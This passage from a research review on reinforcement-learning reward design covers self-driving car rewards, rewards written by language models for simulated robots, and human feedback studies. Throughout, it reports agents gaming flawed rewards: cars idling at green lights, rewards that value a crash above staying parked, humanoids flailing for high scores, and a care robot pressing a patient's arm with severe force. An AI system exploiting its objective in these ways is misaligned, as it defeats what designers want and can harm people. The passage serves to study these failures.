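Both methods rely on the designer to think of useful environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot suggest them. After each version of the reward, the robot proposes the environment expected to reveal the most about what the designer wants. In a simplified driving simulator, 14 robotics experts revised their rewards in response to these proposals. Their final rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations than rewards revised on random environments or on crowded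 ones that looked difficult. Some of the most useful proposals showed the car narrowly avoiding a crash, which an automatic count of violations would have missed. For Hungry Thirsty, such a system could have shown participants the opposite corners before they submitted their rewards.

### Follow-up studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the 30-person study exactly, but two smaller studies tested related skills. The first, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, taken or adapted from those Booth and colleagues had collected. Participants also saw 12 recorded runs, ranked from best to worst by the true measure of success. With no further help, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing.

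The researchers then gave participants a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking. The score uses the same kind of rank correlation as the overfitting tests. Participant 25's reward would lose points for any pair in which an agent that drank throughout collected more reward than one that walked a long way to eat. With this score, people chose the better reward at least 93% of the time. The score adds up the rewards over each run, which most of the 30 participants in the earlier study had failed to do.

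Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied the writing task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They had 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Five saw only the total reward for each recorded run, and the other six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on the first group's rewards reached the landing pad 20% of the time on average, compared with 63% for agents trained on the second group's.

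With so few people, these averages are very uncertain. The spread in the first group is about what you would get if one person's reward had worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards had almost never worked. Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, and some of their rewards still failed. The score also requires someone who can recognise good behaviour in a recording, and it can't reveal a fault that doesn't appear in any of the recorded runs.

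## Rewards for self-driving cars

A driving agent has to weigh many more things than an agent that eats and drinks on a grid, and a mistake in its reward could kill someone. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 of the rewards clearly included shaping and two more were borderline. They reconstructed the whole reward for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the researchers, and for nine of those they had enough information to calculate what a crash was worth.

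### Rewarding the habits of good drivers

The 13 shaped rewards reflect their designers' beliefs about how good drivers behave. Four penalize a car for straying from the centre of its lane. Others penalize changing lanes, steering anywhere but straight ahead, or having the turn signal on, and one gives a bonus for overtaking. Most of these habits suit an ordinary drive but can be dangerous in some situations.

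A careful driver moves over a lane before passing someone who is changing a wheel at the side of a highway. In a 2019 study by Huegle and colleagues, the reward depends on the car's speed, with 0.01 subtracted for each lane change. A car that passes within a metre of the person therefore earns slightly more than one that moves over at the same speed. Collisions appear to have been impossible in the study's simulator, so training couldn't have revealed the problem.

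Keeping to the lane centre is dangerous when a car overtakes a cyclist. Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) gave the car a reward of at most 1 per step and subtracted 0.25 when it drove 1 metre to the side of a planned path. The run ended with a penalty if the car strayed more than 2 metres from the path. A car that gives a cyclist an extra metre of room therefore loses a quarter of the maximum reward at each step, even if the next lane is empty.

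Real goals can also conflict with safety. For example, a penalty for using fuel slightly discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that this differs from a conflict caused by a shaping reward, because if the weights are right, giving up a little of one real goal for another makes the drive better overall. Staying in the centre of the lane is only a means to a good drive, so a car can collect more reward for it while driving worse.

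Eight of the ten papers they examined in detail used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe under the potential theorem. Only one, on a racing game, reported any harm. Its reward encouraged the cars to keep to the middle of the track, so they missed the best line through the course.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

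Knox and colleagues propose a check for any reward. The designer picks two drives that everybody would rank the same way, adds up the reward for each, and sees whether the totals match that ranking. They compared a drive in which the car never leaves its parking space with one that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to the drive with the crash. One of the seven was for the racing game, where a crash matters less.

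For example, the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can score a car that crashes above one that stays parked. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre trip earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane in the crash and 0.00002 for the damage. Its total is about 501, while a parked car earns 0.

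### Working out an acceptable crash rate

Even if a reward ranks the crash below staying parked, it may tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues ask how often a car could crash before its average reward fell to that of a car that never moves. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

p × (reward for success) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash) = reward for staying put

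One of the two rewards that passed the parking check comes from a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues, in which a car must cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres.

| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
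| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

Solving for p gives 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashes on one crossing in six therefore earns as much on average as a car that never sets off. It completes about five safe crossings for each crash and gets halfway through the crossing where it crashes, so it crashes about once every 110 metres. For the break-even point to be one crash in 1,000 kilometres, the collision penalty would have to be about 90,000 instead of 10.

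None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest broke even at about one crash per kilometre, 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for the drunk teenager. Their figures depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close a gap that large.

Such small penalties have a practical purpose. A beginner crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn that it shouldn't drive yet, and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well. Another option is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true size as the car's driving improves, so that the final reward is the one the designer intends.

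### Roach, and the car that waited at green lights

Much of the later work in CARLA uses a reward that compares the car with a model driver. Simple rewards for progress had worked on empty roads, but researchers found that they gave too little guidance in traffic. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion in *CaRL* using Roach, a popular system from 2021. At each step, hand-written rules compute a desired speed, position and heading for the car, and Roach's reward increases as the car gets closer to each. The designers have in effect written a simple driving program, and the agent earns reward for matching it even where it is wrong.

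The program picked the lane and the exact places to change lanes without considering other traffic, and the run ended if the car got more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another vehicle was in the way, the car had to stop on the highway and wait, but often it didn't stop and the two collided.

Roach also learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is 0, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step with no risk of a collision. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green for a short time, so a car that ignores a green light loses some reward for only a few seconds before the light turns red again. Waiting is the better choice for a car early in training, which would probably crash if it drove on. Most of the cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but even after training they slowed down as they approached one, presumably to have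 a better chance of catching the next red light.

The designers were right that a car should stand still at a red light, but they made the same mistake as the participant whose agent could earn reward by drinking forever.

### A reward for completing the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's reward with one based on how much of the route the car completes:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the current step. Each factor p is 1 unless the car breaks a particular rule, in which case the factor falls towards 0. The speeding factor, for instance, drops steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. A car that covers 0.1% of its route in a step while driving 4 km/h too fast earns 0.05 instead of 0.1. A serious violation such as a collision ends the run, so the car can't earn any reward for the rest of the route. T is a further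 penalty of 1 for collisions and red-light violations and is otherwise 0.

A car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, and none by waiting, so it gains nothing from waiting at red lights. The reward still encodes some of its designers' beliefs about good driving. One factor falls from 1 at the centre of the lane to 0 at the lane marking. The designers included it because cars trained without it learned to drive but ignored lanes.

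This reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' parking check. A car that crashes halfway earns up to 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that cars early in training wouldn't learn to avoid driving. Knox and colleagues had pointed out another weakness of measuring progress by distance. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

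### Which reward was better depended on the batch size

Jaeger and colleagues trained cars with each reward and tested them on 36 routes of one to two kilometres with staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The scores are averages over five training runs. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps the learning algorithm averages over for each update to the network.

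| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

At the standard setting of 256, the designers' guidance added 13 points. Anyone who tested only that setting would have concluded, as earlier researchers had, that a simple reward wasn't enough. At 1,024, the same guidance made training fail. Booth and colleagues found a similar dependence in Hungry Thirsty, where changing one setting of the learning algorithm almost completely changed the ranking of rewards.

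With the larger batches, the car trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes. A stationary car on the planned path has a perfect position and heading, and gives up only the reward for speed. An untrained car that drives off risks losing all three rewards. By the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches average out the random variation that might otherwise lead the car to abandon standing still. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same amount of driving, so the car might have learned to drive with Roach's reward if training had run longer.

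Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. Cars trained with the route-completion reward scored 64 when the mini-batch was 16,384 and training used 300 million samples, 30 times as many as before. These cars also had a wider view and a modified network, so the fair comparison is with the same design trained on 10 million samples, which scored 31. Jaeger and colleagues didn't train cars with Roach's reward at this scale. A hand-written driving program scored higher, at 73, but it had advance information about which hazard was coming and special rules for dealing with it.

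The designers' route still influenced the cars after it was removed from the reward, because the cars also saw the planned lane on their input map. They kept following it, including its badly timed lane changes, even though the reward no longer required it. Jaeger and colleagues therefore showed the route only at intersections and widened the cars' view. Collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but the cars missed more turns, and the driving score dropped from 41 to 31 and stayed down until the training was scaled up.

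Jaeger and colleagues also found a case where adding terms helped. For nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, they gave separate rewards for comfort, speed and keeping a safe distance, in the proportions nuPlan uses to score cars. With twice as much training, the score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car. In CARLA, a reward of this kind made driving worse, because a car could earn the comfort and safety rewards by staying still. In nuPlan, each run starts with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, so an untrained model can't start by staying still.

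### Many terms or few

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a 2026 benchmark by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, suggests that a simple reward doesn't by itself produce a robust driver. The researchers trained the same network with two rewards. The simple one covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one added terms for comfort, lane position and other aspects of driving style, and penalized collisions six times as heavily. During training, every simulated car ran a copy of the policy, and each version trained for 100 billion steps, counting every car's steps separately.

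With the simple reward, the cars almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of themselves. They caused at least ten times as many collisions among cars that followed a standard set of traffic rules, and more training brought no steady improvement. The complex reward had the same problem, with an even wider gap. Under both rewards, the cars had trained only with cars that drove exactly as they did.

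The policy trained with the simple reward also drove uncomfortably and kept poorly to lanes, as expected, since the reward covered neither comfort nor lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues partly fixed this by putting human knowledge in a rule-based planner instead of the reward. The planner drives by default, and the learned policy takes over only when all the planner's proposals would lead to a crash, leave the road or make no progress. In difficult situations with rule-following traffic, this combination scored 57, compared with 45 for the learned policy and 24 for the planner alone.

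GigaFlow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), shows that a reward with many terms can work very well. Its designers varied the terms' weights at random during training and gave each car its own weights as an input, so a single network learned many driving styles, from timid to aggressive. Each car met others that behaved differently. Distelzweig and colleagues say this produced robust drivers but took ten days of training and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

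Jaeger and colleagues compare the two approaches on nuPlan. GigaFlow scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, and their own tuned version scored 93.1 with a thousandth as many samples. Both used similar total compute because GigaFlow's simulator is much faster. On this evidence, the number of reward terms matters less than whether training can get past the bad habits those terms encourage and includes enough kinds of traffic.

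Varying the weights during training only postpones the designer's guess, since somebody has to choose the range of weights and then pick a set for the finished car. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a network this way and changed one weight at a time to see what each did. Removing the comfort term raised the number of jolts and hard turns from 0.6 to 5.1 per run, which suggests the term was working as intended. Cutting the weight on lane alignment by a factor of 50 changed almost nothing, apparently because the other terms already kept the car aligned with its lane. As with OpenAI's lane assignments in Dota 2, the designers had added guidance that the agent didn't need.

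### Scoring a reward against a person's judgement

Knox and colleagues' parking check compares two drives. Muslimani and colleagues extended the idea to a whole ranking in 2025 with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the agreement score that helped practitioners choose rewards for Hungry Thirsty. It compares a person's ranking of recorded runs with the ranking by total reward:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

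P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking.

In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking and people's ranking agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The score would be the same if the disagreement were trivial, because it doesn't weight disagreements by how serious they are.

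Adding a potential-based shaping reward, a safe form of shaping, doesn't change the score as long as the runs start from the same situations and have no time limit.

In the Hungry Thirsty study, practitioners chose better rewards when they had the score, and they rated the work as less demanding (2.0 instead of 3.2 on a seven-point scale). They also took about half as long on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only 11 people, and it doesn't include the time needed to rank the runs beforehand. In the 2026 study with the simulated spacecraft, Muslimani and colleagues also found that the workload was about 30% lower.

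Setting the weights by hand was still slow, so they also developed a smooth version of the score that a program can maximize. They tested it on several simulated tasks, including the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where it captured different driving styles better than the usual method. They proved that, in the limit where the smooth version matches the original, random mistakes in the person's choices don't change which reward is best. This holds if the person is more likely to judge each pair correctly than incorrectly.

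A mistaken belief doesn't meet that condition, because it makes the person wrong about the same kind of pair every time. Suppose the person ranking the clips believes that a good driver never changes lanes except to make a turn. When two clips show the car passing the kneeling motorist, this person always prefers the one in which the car stays in its lane. A reward that penalizes lane changes produces the same order, so it matches the person's ranking perfectly and the score is 1.

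Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score may mislead if a person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. Here the person is sincere, so more clips or more careful answers would only confirm the agreement. Somebody would have to count how often cars that stay in their lane hit people at the roadside to find the mistake.

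## Rewards written by language models for simulated robots

Adjusting a reward by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. Since 2023, researchers have had models write reward functions as code, mostly for simulated robots, and revise them based on the robots' performance. These rewards often outperform those written by experts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such systems on a benchmark called BIRD and describes robots that scored well while behaving in ways nobody wanted.

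### How the loop works

Most of these systems repeat the same steps:

1. A person gives the language model a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code with any existing reward removed.
2. The model writes one or more reward functions.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each one.
4. The system scores the policies and reports the results to the model, often with a record of how each term of the reward changed during training.
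5. The model revises the most successful reward, and the loop starts again.

The score in step 4 must be calculated separately from the generated reward, or the model could raise the score just by writing larger numbers into the reward. Singh and colleagues also kept the score separate from the reward in their Hungry Thirsty experiment.

In one BIRD run, a robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed a check for coding errors. After a million training steps, the policy trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the policy trained with the worst never succeeded. The system kept the best reward, and the model revised it using a record of its terms, which included "reach", "press" and "center".

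The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same description, but their results varied, so a single reward would have been unreliable. Training with every reward and measuring the results made up for this. Some of the variation may be luck, because each reward had only one training run.

### Eureka against expert designers

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) started this line of work in *Eureka*, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write rewards. They tested it on 29 tasks, such as making a humanoid run and pouring from a kettle with two robot hands, across ten kinds of simulated robot. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks.

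Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the experts' on 24 of the 29 tasks. The average improvement was 52%, after Ma and colleagues capped each task's score to limit the effect of a few extreme results. In a test on nine tasks, giving the model only the overall score, without a record of the separate reward terms, lowered the average score by 28.6%.

The comparison favoured the experts in that the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards. But Eureka could try 400 rewards for each task (five searches of five rounds, with 16 rewards per round) and select among them by the same measure that decided the final comparison. The result is good evidence that a large automatic search beats the rewards experts had published, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would beat an expert if each had only one attempt.

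### What the weak correlation says about human intuition

Ma and colleagues also checked whether Eureka had just rewritten the experts' rewards in different code. They took every step from a training run, calculated the value each reward would assign to it, and correlated the two sets of values. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward worked much better than the experts'. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that contradict human intuition.

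The code they print for two of these negatively correlated rewards supports a more modest reading. One reward, for opening a cabinet drawer, has two terms for bringing the gripper to the handle, each worth at most 1. A third term grows exponentially as the drawer opens, from 1 when it is closed to about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success. The reward therefore mostly measures the outcome, as the textbooks recommend.

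The other reward is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. It seems to contain a mistake, because an object half a turn away from the target can earn as much for its orientation as one that matches exactly. This reward still did better than the expert's, so a high score doesn't show that the formula reflects a better understanding of the task.

Two rewards can also be weakly correlated and still favour the same behaviour. In the office building, a reward of 1 for leaving and a reward of 1 for each correct turn give different numbers at almost every step, but both lead the robot out.

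The BIRD researchers measured the distance between rewards after removing any potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from three of the four systems they checked were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.9. On four simpler movement tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45. These results suggest that models and people often reward similar things, but they don't refute the earlier finding, because the tasks and language models differed from Eureka's. One possible reason for the similarity is that the models had read about these public benchmarks in training.

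Generated rewards that were closer to the human reward didn't work better. The correlation between distance from the human reward and score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on the others. Many different rewards can evidently train a good policy.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. When Eureka started from the expert's reward, it did better than both the expert and the ordinary version of Eureka on every task they tried. In the kettle task, as in Hungry Thirsty, the expert had the right idea of the solution but the wrong numbers. Once both hands were near their handles, the expert's reward added 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance in metres between the spout and the bucket's handle. This term was negative if the distance was more than 25 centimetres, so the robot lost reward for getting both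 hands into place. GPT-4 kept the same quantities but changed the term to 1 − d, along with several weights, and success rose from 11% to 91%.

### Comparing the systems that followed

Later systems changed how the search works. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) objected that Eureka keeps only the best reward in each round and so discards others that might have led to better ones. REvolve keeps a varied population of rewards and combines terms from different ones. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges its attempts in a tree, so it can return to an earlier branch. RDA, the system in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), uses a vision-language model to judge from images how well the robot carried out the instruction.

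The BIRD researchers compared these four systems and two others, R\* and CARD, on up to 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every system except CARD trained 40 policies per search. REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth. None of the other systems was consistently better than another. REvolve normally ranks rewards by people's preferences, but here it used the benchmark's scores.

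They then tested 30 design choices, some from published systems and some of their own, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- keeping four turns of the conversation in the model's context

Many choices that had sounded promising, including several of the researchers' own, made little or no clear difference. The researchers had more success when they tried 24 variations on RDA and kept changes that seemed to help. This search produced two new systems that ranked first and second overall. The ranking held when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used for development.

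Revising the reward, the central idea of Eureka's loop, helped on only some tasks. With 16 rewards in total, Eureka did about equally well on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results.

### High scores for flailing and hopping

HumanoidBench (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. In the walking task, the robot must keep a forward speed close to 1 metre per second without falling. In the crawling task, it must keep the same speed inside a tunnel. Each task comes with a reward that combines speed with posture and effort, which the BIRD researchers call the reference reward. The language model had no access to this reward, but most of the systems used it to rank the policies.

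The researchers filmed 67 learned policies on these tasks. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed as they moved. To check whether reinforcement learning was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies. The reference reward was therefore at fault, because it didn't distinguish walking or crawling from other ways of earning the same reward.

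Whether unnatural behaviour is a problem depends on the task. Only winning matters in Go, so AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner moves were not a fault. But a person who asks for a walking robot usually wants it to move naturally as well as at the right speed.

*Assistax* (2025) provides five simulated tasks in which a robot helps a person with limited mobility. A policy trained to scratch an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause a real person severe pain. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but they didn't prevent this. The policy did poorly on a separate reward in Assistax that represents the patient's preferences.

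The study of human ratings was small. Its two raters were both authors of the paper and knew its purpose, but not which system had produced each clip. They agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The low naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench are more reliable, since 70 of the 73 were the lowest possible. Across all the tasks rated for naturalness, most successes looked acceptable, and only 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness.

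How well the benchmark agreed with the raters about completion varied a lot. All scores here run from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple movement) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (patient care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

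The raters were harsher than the benchmark on HumanoidBench and more generous on Assistax. The benchmark may have been more accurate on Assistax, because the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient.

### Whose beliefs the reward encodes

Reward code written by a language model contains the model's assumptions about the solution. In the button-press run, one assumption was that a robot should be rewarded for reaching towards the button. The search can correct mistaken assumptions because a reward that trains a bad policy gets a low score and is discarded.

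The score contains the benchmark designers' assumptions. On HumanoidBench, the designers in effect assumed that a humanoid with the right speed and posture would be walking. That holds for people, but a robot can meet both conditions without walking. The search can't correct this mistake, and a better search is more likely to exploit it.

Task descriptions can be wrong too. The official description of DoorOpenInward, one of Eureka's tasks, asks for an open door to be closed, but the score appears to require opening it, as the name suggests. A search guided by the score could at least recover from this error.

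If another model judges the robot, that model's criterion for success replaces the benchmark's. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. For one task, the instructions were to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. RDA's first rewards led it to lean its torso against the package and push, which always got the package to the target.

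The instruction doesn't mention hands. But GPT-5, which both wrote and judged the rewards, had divided the task into seven parts, including placing both hands on the box. It therefore marked the leaning robot down and rewrote the reward so that forward movement counted only when both hands were touching the box. Most people would probably prefer the result, but the requirement began as the model's assumption about how to push a box, and the model then used it to define success.

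Lee and colleagues report that this kind of judging clearly helped. On four HumanoidBench tasks, robots trained with RDA scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for robots trained on the benchmark's own rewards. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. A different language model, GPT-4.1, gave the instruction-following scores, so they too depend on a model's standard for good behaviour.

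BIRD found that a language model judge was least reliable on policies with high benchmark scores. For these policies, the ratings from Claude Opus 5 differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Claude may have been right to disagree in some cases, since the benchmark gives high scores to flailing robots, but the human raters disagreed with the benchmark much less.

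### Whether search can replace human guesswork

The BIRD researchers cautiously compare their results to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human intuition. Their results support this for choosing the terms and weights of a reward, and to some extent for designing the search. They add that a better search helps only if its objective captures what people want.

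Hazra and colleagues make the stronger objection that a designer who could write a good measure of success for the search could probably write a good reward just as easily. This goes too far for a task like opening a drawer, where anyone can check how far the drawer has opened, but it is much harder to know how to reward each movement of the arm. A search lets the designer specify only the result, and uses measurement instead of guesswork to work out how to reach it.

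The objection is much stronger when the way a robot does something is part of the goal. Eureka's measure for a running humanoid was only its forward speed. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments. The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump. After the person asked for running, the robot waddled like a duck with its torso low, and after another correction it hopped on one foot. The next revision dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it back. Most of the 20 people who later compared the final version with Eureka's original preferred the final version, although it was slower. The comments had added parts of the meaning of "running" that the original measure left out.

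REvolve makes people's judgement the target of the search. In each round, ten people compared 20 pairs of videos each, and the system turned their choices into scores. New raters then judged the finished driving policies. The version guided by people received a rating of 1,575, compared with 1,529 for the version guided by a hand-written measure and 1,586 for a human driver. The 46-point gap between the two versions means that raters would prefer the one guided by people about 57% of the time. The improvement is modest and comes from only two runs of each search. The raters also judged clips of 30 to 40 seconds, so this method can miss what a short video doesn't show, such as how hard a robot is pressing on somebody's arm.

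## People training a virtual dog with praise and scolding

The people who rated videos for REvolve judged driving after it had happened, but a person can also take the place of the reward function by watching an agent and responding to each action as it happens. The trainer doesn't have to write a formula or know how to program. An algorithm still has to interpret the responses, though, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats "good dog" as a reward to collect as often as possible, which experiments suggest is not what people mean by it.

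### The path, the garden and the house

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to train a cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must keep out of. After each move, the trainer sets a slider between −1 and 1, with marks for a mild electric shock (−1), scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (0.5) and treats (1).

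Ho and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how trainers expect a dog to learn. Trainers might expect the dog to treat feedback as reward and choose the actions that bring the most total reward over time. Or they might expect it to treat feedback as a comment on whether the action was correct, and so choose the action with the most positive feedback in each place without considering feedback on later actions.

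Both dogs learn the same thing if the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press. They can differ when the feedback contains a positive cycle, like the one that kept the bicycle circling. Suppose a trainer praises every correct step, including a step out of the garden, scolds every step within or into the garden, and gives treats when the dog enters the house. The dog could then walk round this loop:

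| Step | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Going straight to the house earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points, and then the run ends. Three laps of the loop earn 3 points, and the dog can keep going. With a discount rate of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 points, compared with about 2.5 for going home, so a dog that treats feedback as reward will never go home. If the dog instead treats feedback as comment on its actions, it goes home at once, because on the last path tile it was given treats for stepping right and scolded for stepping down, so it steps right.

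### What the trainers did

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move on the grid. For 36 of them, the feedback on the loop's six steps added up to more than zero, and the average total was +1.20. About nine in ten also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, so they evidently didn't think the scoldings would discourage a dog from following the loop.

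Ho and colleagues then grouped the trainers by their patterns of feedback. One group of 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the comment hypothesis predicts. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Twelve of these 17 had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand, so most had understood it. Their feedback resembles the rewards of the experts who ranked states in Hungry Thirsty, and a dog that treats it as reward can earn more by pacing up and down the path. A dog that treats it as comment also has a problem, because praise for walking in both directions doesn't show which way to go. Only one of the 39 trainers gave feedback that suited a dog that maximizes reward.

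Because trainers might behave differently with a dog they get to know, the second experiment had 37 people train one dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, though the trainers believed it was responding to them. It improved, did the task perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. Of the 37 trainers, 24 still gave the loop a positive total, and the average was +0.67. Trainers praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but they didn't stop.

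### Trainers who kept paying for the loop

In a 2019 follow-up, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues first checked whether the slider's mixture of shocks and words had confused people. The mixture made no clear difference. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people who could give only physical rewards and punishments, and of 35 of 40 who could give only words.

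A longer version of the second experiment gave weaker support to the comment hypothesis. After the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days, the average total for the loop was only +0.19, which could be due to chance. Trainers seem to wean a dog off praise eventually, which the simple idea that feedback marks an action as right or wrong doesn't explain. But they were still rewarding correct steps on the path, and the experiment tested only this one loop.

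The strongest evidence comes from three further experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner actually responded to feedback. Trainers had ten game days of up to ten steps each. Some trained a learner that maximized its total feedback, and others trained one that used feedback to infer which behaviour they wanted. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach the whole task only to the learners that inferred the wanted behaviour. The feedback-maximizing learners tended to collect praise on the path without entering the house, and the algorithms that were better at maximizing reward were generally harder to train.

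A trainer who noticed this could have stopped praising the steps along the path, but people didn't cut this praise any faster for learners that were exploiting it. In one experiment, they gave slightly more of it to the learners that planned ahead. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

In simulations, a trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or back along the path eventually taught every kind of learner. People didn't train that way, at least not within ten short days and with a cartoon dog on a screen. They might learn to with more practice.

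Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain why treating praise as comment makes sense for the learner too. In their example, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. If Allen wrote that way only to earn praise, he would have no reason to continue after the mentor stopped reading his work. If he takes the praise as information about good writing, he can keep using that information. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the mentor's praise is information about value, and an algorithm that maximizes praise wrongly treats value as reward.

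### TAMER: predict the feedback and act on it

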